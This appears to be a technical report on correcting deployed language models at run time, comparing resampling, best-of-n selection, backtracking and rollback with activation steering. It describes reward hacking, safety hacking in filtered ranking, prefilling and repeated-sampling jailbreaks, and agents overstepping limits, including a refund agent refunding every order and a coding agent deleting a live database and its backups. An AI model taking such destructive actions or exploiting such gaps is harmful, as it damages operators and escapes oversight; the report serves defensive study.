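# Resampling and Rollback versus Activation Editing for Correcting Misbehaving Language Models

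## How a running model can be corrected

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies deploy these models as chat assistants and, increasingly, as agents, which are connected to tools so that their output can run code, edit a file or move money. Occasionally a deployed model produces something unsafe or wrong. Its developer can retrain it, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output. But retraining is slow and can't fix a reply that is already going wrong. Operators therefore also need ways to correct a model while it runs, without changing its weights.

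Methods for correcting a running model fall into two families. Output-level recovery discards some or all of the model's output and has the model generate a replacement, without changing its internal computation. Activation-level correction changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, while it generates. This report discusses retraining, prompting (rewording the model's instructions) and input filters (which block a request before it reaches the model) only for comparison.

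An operator can correct a model by retraining it or by intervening while it runs. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, observe that methods that update the weights add little computation at run time but are hard to reconfigure, whereas an operator can adjust an add-on to a frozen model at any time. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, write that an operator can adapt a model at run time through its parameters, input, internal representations or output distribution, and treat repeated sampling and search as further techniques.

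One invented example will serve throughout. A customer asks an online shop to refund a single order. The shop's agent looks up the account, finds twelve orders, and begins refunding all of them. The example is plausible, since Digital Today reports an IBM executive's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

### How a model generates a token

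The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer $\ell$ as

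$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the vector and each $\Delta$ is what one part of the layer contributes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

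$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then samples one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next token.

Suppose that after the words "I will refund" the agent's model gives a probability of 0.94 to "order" and 0.05 to "all". About one attempt in twenty will wrongly continue with "all". Every later distribution then depends on that word, and a plan to refund twelve orders becomes a natural continuation. A second draw from the same point would probably give "order", but only if the software samples. Some operators always take the most probable token, in which case a second attempt from an identical context will normally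 repeat the first.

### Where a correction can enter

The earliest point at which an operator can correct a running model is inside its stack of layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever an operator adds at one layer carries forward to all later layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) identifies this property as what makes such edits possible. Operators commonly add a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with some behaviour, to strengthen or weaken that behaviour. One standard estimate of the direction is the difference between the model's average activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) follows the usual practice of editing a single middle layer, so that the remaining layers can incorporate the change into a coherent next token.

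A correction can also change the probabilities of possible next tokens. In the tokenwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, a separately trained scorer estimates how good the finished reply would be if a given token came next, and the software raises or lowers that token's probability accordingly. This method falls between the two families because it neither discards generated text nor edits activations.

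Output-level recovery covers corrections made after the model has generated text. Software can reject a block of tokens, or a whole reply, and sample another. With an agent, software can also step in after the model writes an action but before the action runs. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how to run such systems, describes mechanisms that intercept unsafe tool calls at this stage. It distinguishes them from rollback and re-execution, which follow a failed attempt. Until it runs, an action such as a refund is only text, and discarding it wastes a little computing time.

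In the refund case, resampling would discard the proposed refund of all twelve orders before it executes and draw a new action from the same context. Backtracking would cut the reply back to a point before the word "all" and continue from there. Checkpoint rollback would restore the agent's context and the shop's records to a state saved before the mistaken refunds. A trajectory restart would abandon the attempt and begin again from the customer's message. Activation editing would keep the conversation as it stands and shift the model's internal state during generation, so that the model is less likely to overstep the request.

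Output-level recovery selects among outputs the model would already produce, while activation-level correction changes which outputs are likely. In the numerical example, resampling leaves the probability of "all" at 0.05 and discards the bad draws, provided something recognises them. An activation edit is meant to lower that probability, but it may also change others, including some that nobody wanted to change. If a misleading line in the customer's file had raised the probability of "all" to 0.9, resampling would have to discard about nine drafts in ten.

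*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes internal steering as two steps, first finding how the model represents a concept and then steering that representation on new inputs. An operator can switch the steering on or off, or adjust it for each request. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually lack, although they can still see the output and discard it.

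### The correction loop

Most corrections follow the same loop. The system detects a problem, intervenes, and checks the result. If the correction has failed, the system stops or hands the case to a person.

The detector is whatever judges that an output or internal state is bad. It may be a classifier, a reward model (a model trained to score replies), a software test, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) or a person. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's detector as a function that takes the task's goal and the record of steps so far and returns 1 for an error or 0 for none. It treats whether to intervene now or wait as a separate decision. In its collection of 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop applications, the agents corrected 725 without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the record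 never shows the agent recognising the error. Recovery was much less common in the web tasks, at 66 of 201 errors.

That is a reason to wait before intervening, but its strength depends on how much harm the agent could do in a few more steps. An agent that clicks in the wrong box and detects the error three steps later has lost only seconds, while the refund agent may refund three orders in that time. *AgentTether* (2026), a system for supervising agents, sets its detection thresholds by risk, so it reacts most readily to destructive actions and least readily to information gathering. It also limits how often it can intervene, so that repeated corrections do not pile up.

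In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built and measured the whole loop from detection to repair, mostly on small open models. The detectors that worked best were plain software checks. One recomputed a total from the tool results the agent had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor of the agents' behaviour caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. An equivalent software check for the refund agent would compare the orders in the proposed refund with the order in the request, and would need no machine learning.

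Such checks are possible only when someone can state in advance what a correct result looks like. For vaguer failures, operators often use another language model as a judge, but the judge Dubey measured caught only 55% of failures. It caught every case where the agent strayed from its goal, but only 18% of cases where a tool returned corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted content on the same runs.

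Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then reran them from there. Resampling alone corrected 16% of them. Adding a message that named the failed check, without giving the right answer, corrected 45%. The 45% figure measures rollback combined with prompting, since the message changes the model's context. Over all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run became incorrect, because the checks had flagged none of them. A detector with more false alarms would have rolled back correct runs too, and might have made some of them fail.

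A test of a correction needs to check that the agent is still making progress as well as that the error has gone, since an agent that halts has also stopped misbehaving. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes the test used for Wink, a system that adds guidance to a coding agent's context when the agent misbehaves. A recovery counted only if the misbehaviour did not return within 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. This is a sensible standard for a local repair, but it does not measure whether the agent finished the task.

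The loop also needs a stopping condition. Dubey found that when the tool itself was broken, retrying returned the same broken result, so it was more useful to give up early. Agents stuck in a loop stopped at step 10, when previously they had continued to step 30.

Always-on steering adds the same vector at every token without checking for misbehavior, so it edits good replies as well as bad ones and has no detector to trigger a handover. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional version, activation capping, which measures the activations at every token but changes them only when their component along a chosen direction leaves a set range. This built-in detector measures the model's state rather than its reply, and that measurement may not show how harmful the reply is. When Lu and colleagues told a model to play an angel or a demon, both roles moved it about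 equally far from its usual assistant character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Four kinds of failure

How well a correction works depends a good deal on why the model failed. If the model fails only occasionally, as with the one refund in twenty above, most of its outputs are good, so resampling will usually produce a good one.

A persistent tendency is a failure that appears in most draws. The same model can show a lapse in one context and a tendency in another. Lu and colleagues asked three open models harmful questions and got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When they added instructions to play a character likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%. Resampling with those instructions in place mostly produces more harmful answers. Dubey rescued 16% of failed runs by plain resampling, which suggests that in most of them something in the context or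 the model made the error likely to recur.

Drift is a gradual departure from normal behaviour over a long conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in which other AI models played the users. The models stayed close to their assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI itself. This is a safety concern because models further from the assistant character were more likely to answer harmful requests.

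Drift seems to build up through the conversation rather than through the model's own momentum. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell, but it was a poor predictor of how far that reply moved from the previous one. Resampling the last reply therefore leaves the cause in place, while going back several turns would delete messages that a real user wrote. Drift is also hard to notice. None of the step-by-step monitors that Dubey tried caught slow goal drift, although they caught most abrupt changes of goal.

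The last kind of error is one the model has already acted on in the world. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call deleted both the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that the cloud provider's interface required no confirmation. Resampling the model's output or editing its activations cannot restore a deleted database. Rollback helps only if a saved state exists somewhere the agent's mistake could not affect.

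Even then, rollback may restore only part of what changed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* notes that restoring an agent's own state does not undo its tools' effects on the outside world, which need a separate compensation mechanism. The shop would have to ask the payment provider to reverse eleven refunds, and perhaps write to the customer to explain the reversals.

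## Resampling and best-of-n selection

Output-level recovery has two simple forms. Threshold resampling draws new outputs one at a time until a detector accepts one. Best-of-n selection draws a fixed number of outputs, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. An output may be a whole reply, an agent's next action or a single step of reasoning.

### Threshold resampling

The procedure has four steps:

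1. The software draws a draft from the model, given the current context.
2. The detector judges the draft.
3. If the detector accepts the draft, the software returns it, or lets the agent's action run, and stops.
4. If the detector rejects it, the software discards it and goes back to step 1. After n rejected drafts the software gives up, and either refuses or hands the case to a person.

Three numbers decide how well this works on a given request. Let p be the share of the model's drafts that are bad, m the detector's miss rate (the share of bad drafts it accepts) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of good drafts it rejects). A random draft is then both bad and accepted with probability pm, and both good and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Residual risk, the probability that an output is bad although the detector accepted it, is the bad share of everything the detector lets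 through:

$$\text{residual risk} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a detector misses 10% of bad drafts and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. When it accepts a draft, the odds that the draft is bad fall by a factor of about ten. This is enough if one draft in ten is bad, since the residual risk is then 0.01/0.892, or about 1.1%. If nine in ten are bad, the same reduction is far too small and leaves a residual risk of 0.09/0.188, or about 48%.

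The number of draws appears nowhere in that formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact probability that the procedure ends with a good output. In the notation used here, with a = (1 − p)(1 − f) for "good and accepted" and s = a + pm for "accepted", it is

$$S_n = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one of n independent drafts passes, and it climbs towards 1 as n grows. The fraction a/s is one minus the residual risk, and it stays where it is. For the case where nine drafts in ten are bad, the formula gives these figures:

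| Drafts allowed | Something passes | Good output returned | Bad output returned | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% | 9% | 48% |
| 5 | 65% | 34% | 31% | 48% |
| 10 | 88% | 46% | 42% | 48% |
| 20 | 98% | 51% | 47% | 48% |

With a larger budget, the system answers more of the requests it would otherwise have refused or handed over, but nearly half of those additional answers are bad. The share of customers who receive a bad output rises from 9% to 47%, yet an operator who tracks only how often the system produces an output will see steady improvement.

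A better detector or a lower p reduces residual risk. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% brings the 48% down to about 8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to zero barely changes it, because false alarms mostly lead to extra draws. They matter when no extra draws are available. Iyengar examined a language model that judged software patches written by a coding agent. With a single attempt per issue, accepting only patches that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches.

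Whether an operator should resample at all depends on how much harm a bad output does. If a bad output does c times as much harm as a good one does good, accepting a draft is worthwhile only while the residual risk is below 1/(1 + c). At c = 4 the limit is 20%, and the residual risk with the detector above exceeds it once more than about 71% of drafts are bad. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this trade-off on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the ordinary unit tests as the detector and a far more thorough test suite as the ground truth. At c = 4 the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they treated computation as free. When c was high enough, the best number was zero.

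### Correlated drafts and shared errors

The arithmetic so far treats p as known and fixed, but in practice p varies between requests, which changes the result a good deal. For example, if nine requests in ten are easy, with about 1.1% of drafts bad, and one in ten is hard, with 90% bad, the average share of bad drafts is still 10%, and the residual risk over all requests on a single draw is still 1.1%. But if the software resamples until a draft passes, every hard request eventually yields an accepted draft, and nearly half of those drafts are bad. This raises the residual risk over all requests to about 4.9%.

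Each rejection is therefore evidence that the request is hard. In this example, a draft that passes on the first try is bad 1.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for one that passes on the second try and about 45% for one that passes on the third. Operators could stop after one or two rejections or hold later drafts to a stricter standard.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed grew as they allowed more attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. The size of the effect differed between models, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gentle for the Code Llama family.

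Extra drafts are also less useful than expected from the average success rate, because problems vary in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. They actually do so on 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Drawing some of the drafts from a different model helps only a little, because models can fail on the same problems, as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B tend to do. Mixing those two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with about five if their failures had been independent.

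Refusals of harmful requests seem to cluster similarly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated the same prompts with different random seeds and found that the model's decision to refuse or comply flipped at a mean rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, which favours the most probable token. This suggests that p is close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, and that plain resampling is most likely to work on the minority in between. Attackers can also exploit the randomness by repeating a borderline request until the model produces a compliant response.

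Detectors can share errors too. An operator facing a 48% residual risk might add a second detector and accept only drafts that both accept. Residual risk falls to about 9% if the two have the same error rates and err independently, but stays at 48% if they miss exactly the same drafts.

Evidence suggests that language models used as judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar used verdicts from eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the share of correct answers among those accepted barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of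 wrong answers by a quarter. It also raised the share of questions that ended with a correct answer by 4.8 percentage points when the system drew 64 answers to each. Majority voting reinforces the verdict that most judges already give, so it helps only where most of them reject the wrong answers.

The miss rate also depends on the model that writes the drafts. Iyengar found that the standard HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, but they make fewer of them, which is why Stroebl and colleagues could report that weaker models have more wrong programs among those that pass. An operator who upgrades the model and keeps the old detector needs to measure m again. With reward models, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the score threshold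 for each model.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection uses a score in place of a yes-or-no verdict, usually from a reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set out the algorithm:

1. Draw n drafts independently from the same context.
2. Have the reward model score each one.
3. Return the draft with the highest score.

Best-of-n selection generates n drafts, unless the software stops weak ones early, and always returns one, even when all n are bad. If the score were perfect, selection would fail only in that case, with probability pⁿ, where p is the probability that a single draft is bad. Four drafts reduce the failure rate to one in 10,000 when p = 0.1, but sixteen drafts still leave it at 19% when p = 0.9.

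Selection changes which replies users see, and theorists measure the size of that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This quantity is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A small value implies that the selected replies still resemble the original model's, and so that its abilities are largely intact. The calculation for best-of-n is short. Rank all possible replies by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n drafts then lands at rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence from the original model is

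$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Researchers long took the exact KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 0.64 for four drafts to 1.84 for sixteen and 4.55 for 256. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every individual reply is improbable, as with long texts, but can be far too high otherwise. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

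Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate, the probability that the selected reply outscores a fresh draft from the original model, is at most n/(n + 1). The fresh draft and the n candidates make n + 1 draws, and each is equally likely to be the best. The win rate is therefore at most 80% with four candidates and 94% with sixteen, so the first few candidates bring most of the benefit.

The divergence bound gives only limited assurance of safety, because best-of-n can make a particular reply up to n times as likely as it is under the original model. If the original model produces some harmful reply once in 10,000 drafts and the reward model scores it above all others, best-of-256 returns it about once in 40 runs.

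### Over-optimising an imperfect score

A reward model's score is the draft's real quality plus some error. Picking the highest score favours both good drafts and drafts whose error happens to be large and positive. A very large error is unlikely among four drafts, but there will probably be one among thousands, and the draft with that error will tend to be selected. Beyond some point, increasing n therefore raises the selected draft's score while lowering its real quality, which researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

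*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by treating a fixed "gold" reward model as the ground truth and selecting with smaller proxy models. The coefficients of the resulting curves changed smoothly with the proxy's size, which made the peak gold score predictable. More training data also raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted the best achievable gain to the square root of the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. Over that 500-fold increase in data, the square root rises by about 40%.

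Huang and colleagues explain the peak with a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a policy that reliably gives good replies. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's ordinary drafts. C, which they call coverage, is large when the original model rarely produces good replies. The term C/n shrinks with more drafts because a good reply is more likely to be among them. The term √n·ε grows because the search includes more unusual drafts, on which the reward model is less reliable. They also prove that this growth is real in some cases, not the result of a loose bound.

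The number of drafts, n, must be large enough to find good replies but small enough to limit exposure to the reward model's errors. Even at the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the theoretical optimum is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, the shortfall at ε = 0.01 is about 0.046, compared with an optimum of 0.01.

Huang and colleagues propose a sampler that draws many drafts, computes a cutoff from their scores, and weights each draft in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. It then samples a reply according to those weights instead of always taking the top one. The setting β controls how strongly the sampler favors high-scoring drafts. For any fixed β, the guarantee on quality holds no matter how many drafts the operator adds.

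They tested both methods with 8,192 drafts per question, using the small model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with a weak reward model (1.4 billion parameters) left accuracy 5.6% below that of a single draft, while their sampler barely changed it. With the strongest reward model (7 billion parameters), best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and their sampler improved it by 12.4%. The comparison favored the sampler, since they used the best value of β but did not tune the number of drafts for best-of-n. The results still support the main point that a large n is dangerous mainly when the reward model is poor.

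Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on plain best-of-n than the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. They measure success by win rate instead of average quality, and the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong one of two ordinary drafts. Both choices match how developers usually train and evaluate reward models, by asking which of two replies is better. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that only sample and score.

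The two results are compatible. The cases where best-of-n does badly on average quality involve rare replies that the reward model badly misjudges, and such replies hardly affect a win rate. Which result matters more therefore depends on what the operator wants to measure. A win rate counts a clumsy apology and a refund of twelve orders as one loss each. Average quality seems the better measure for correcting unsafe behaviour, where a few failures may do most of the harm, so the warning from Huang and colleagues carries more weight there. If every failure is equally bad, so that outputs are either right or wrong, the two analyses agree that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

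Sriraman and Block accept that too large an n also leads to reward hacking under their measures, and they offer a simpler remedy. The software draws n drafts, keeps the top n/M by score and returns one of those at random. With 100 drafts and M = 10, it picks from the best ten. M limits how strongly the procedure can favour any one reply, so adding drafts does no harm, but someone still has to choose M.

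Choosing n or M requires some examples with known answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found, with three models on GSM8K, that the reward model's score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the peak can't be detected from the score alone. Iyengar's method fits its formulas to a small labelled pilot, then uses them to choose the number of drafts, the models and the amount of checking. In most comparisons, versions of it came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot can also show whether to use a score at all. Selecting the answer with the highest combined score from a set of detectors reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% from accepting and rejecting with judges, but on GPQA it reached about 43%, below the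 result with a single judge.

### Filtering first, then ranking

Many deployed systems combine the two methods by drawing several drafts, rejecting those that a safety model flags, and returning the highest-scoring draft that remains. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this combination can fail badly as the number of drafts grows, although it looks safer than ranking alone because the filter removes most of the unsafe drafts first. In this failure, called safety hacking, the system returns an unsafe reply that passes the safety model.

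This failure happens in two stages. In the first, called contamination, the filter lets a few unsafe drafts through. In the second, called amplification, the ranking picks those drafts disproportionately often. For example, the refund agent's filter might miss an occasional proposal to refund all twelve orders. If its reward model learned from customer satisfaction scores, that proposal could outrank every correct one, because a customer who receives twelve refunds may be very satisfied.

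The risk depends on the upper tails of the scores, that is, on how often drafts of each kind score very highly. Suppose that no safe draft can score above some level t, and that one draft in 100 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. The system returns an unsafe reply whenever at least one such draft appears among the n it draws, so the probability of failure is at least

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

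This is about 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 500. At n = 1 it is 0.01.

Increasing n can make an unsafe reply almost certain even when safe scores have no hard ceiling. Let A(t) be the probability that a draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B(t) be the probability that a draft is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. If t can rise with n so that n·A(t) goes to zero while n·B(t) goes to infinity, then the probability of returning an unsafe reply goes to 1, because a large batch will almost certainly contain an unsafe draft that passes the filter and scores above t, but no safe draft that does.

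Best-of-n selection can return an unsafe reply even when the filter's error rate is low. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the unsafe drafts that pass the filter have total probability ε, and the average errors of both the safety model and the reward model shrink with ε. Sampling a few multiples of 1/ε drafts still makes an unsafe reply very likely. An operator who has measured only the filter's accuracy can't tell whether the system has this problem.

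Their simulation assumed that 39% of drafts were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and 60% were correctly rejected. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out on the unsafe drafts as on the safe ones. The share of unsafe replies rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted drafts kept the share near its starting rate, so the reward model's ranking caused the rise.

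The effect on real language models was much smaller. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 replies from Qwen2.5 7B to each of 714 harmful test prompts, filtered them with the safety model Llama Guard 3 8B and ranked the remaining replies with the Beaver reward model. They used a separate classifier's labels as the ground truth for safety, so its errors affect the results. When at least one reply passed the filter, the system returned an unsafe one 9.1% of the time with one reply per prompt and 13.4% of the time with 256.

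With Skywork in place of Beaver as the reward model, and the same drafts and filter, the rate fell to 6.8% at 256 drafts. In both cases, all the drafts were unsafe for only 1.6% of prompts. The difference came from prompts with both safe and unsafe drafts, where Beaver selected an unsafe draft in 11.7% of cases and Skywork in 5.3%. More drafts can therefore make a filtered system safer or less safe depending on the reward model, so the operator has to test the filter and the reward model together.

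As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues adapt the sampler of Huang and colleagues. They first apply the filter, then cap extreme scores and sample by weight instead of taking the maximum. This limits amplification to a level that does not depend on the number of drafts. It cannot repair contamination, because the sampler cannot identify which accepted drafts are unsafe. The sampler protects against a reward model that ranks unsafe drafts highly, but it can do worse than plain ranking when the reward model ranks drafts well. With Skywork, whose ranking already favoured safe drafts, it returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time at 256 drafts, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. The theory applies only to independent drafts, so it does not cover methods that steer towards high scores during generation.

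### Searching within a reply

These methods score partial replies and devote computation to the promising ones. Beam search starts with a few partial replies, extends each in several ways and keeps the best. Monte Carlo tree search explores a branching set of continuations before choosing one. Both have improved results on reasoning problems, and one might expect them to improve safety too.

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-n blocked more attacks than beam search or tree search when each method used the same amount of computation. They tested Llama 3 8B against an attack that dictates the opening words of the model's reply, and scored drafts with the small safety model Llama Guard 3 1B. At about 90 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt, the attack succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-n, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search.

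The cause was that the search methods call the reward model for every continuation they consider at every step, while best-of-n calls it once per finished draft. Increasing the continuations in beam search from two to four cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 56%, but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Qiu and colleagues add that safety questions are open-ended, so agreement among drafts can't be used to check the results of a search, as it can in mathematics.

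Their own method, SAFFRON-1, keeps the search and changes the reward model. An ordinary reward model returns one number for one partial reply, so comparing 20 possible next tokens takes 20 calls. The modified model returns a score for every possible next token in a single call. They trained it from Llama Guard 3 1B on four million token-level scores, and they bar the search from using any token that never appeared in the training data, because the model's scores for those tokens are unreliable. With the same computing budget for every defence, the attack succeeded at these rates on two sets of harmful prompts:

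| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 needed around 60 trillion operations to bring the success rate down to about 40%, while the best alternative needed around 190 trillion. Widening the search also lowered the success rate on Harmful HEx-PHI, from 82.7% when the search kept one partial reply at a time to 33.6% when it kept 64.

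These are large improvements on a very hard case, but one attack in three still succeeds. With no defence, nearly nine replies in ten were harmful, which is close to the p = 0.9 example, where selection has few good drafts to choose from. The experiments cover only one type of attack and replies of at most 32 tokens, so they do not show whether a reply that starts safely stays safe over several paragraphs. The modified reward model works only with language models that share its tokenizer, and it protects only models that the developer hosts, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the search.

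## Backtracking within a reply

Backtracking corrects a reply while the model is still writing it, instead of resampling a finished draft. It removes part or all of the text, and the model continues from an earlier point. In the refund example, cutting the reply back to just before "all" returns the chance of that word to about 5%. If the model carries on instead, it will probably complete the mistaken plan.

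### Why a bad opening persists

Each token depends on the text before it, so a reply that has begun to comply with a harmful request tends to keep complying. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models continue. The share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. A reply that begins with a refusal likewise tends to keep refusing. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

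Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. People rarely write training examples that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces the bad openings that training could penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that once a refusal has started, even a model without safety training assigns the rest of it a high probability, so training has little left to correct there. Their proof assumes that the model is nearly certain about later tokens, but in the models they measured, the probability of the expected next token was only around 0.5, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

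Harmful text inserted later in a reply causes the same problem as a harmful opening. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at random points and inserted a short harmful passage. Llama 2 7B continued harmfully in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the passage's length. Training the model to recover from harmful openings reduced this to between 18% and 34%, and training it to recover from passages inserted at random points reduced it to between 3% and 6%. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, show the same weakness. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% when it was started with 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning.

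Models often retain enough information to recognise the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests when its reply opened with 100 harmful tokens. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn raised the refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model could evidently still refuse, but ordinary generation usually did not trigger a refusal.

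Developers can also train a model to change course without deleting anything, as Peng and colleagues did. But the reply then still contains the harmful text that came before the recovery, and even partial instructions for something dangerous may be harmful. Deletion removes that text from the reply the user receives.

### A token that discards the whole reply

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a reset token when a reply turns unsafe and then write a new reply. The serving software discards everything up to and including the token, so the user receives only the second reply. The first stays in the model's context, where it may help the model produce a safer one. Because the unsafe text remains there, it is the token and the training behind it that stop the model from continuing in the same way.

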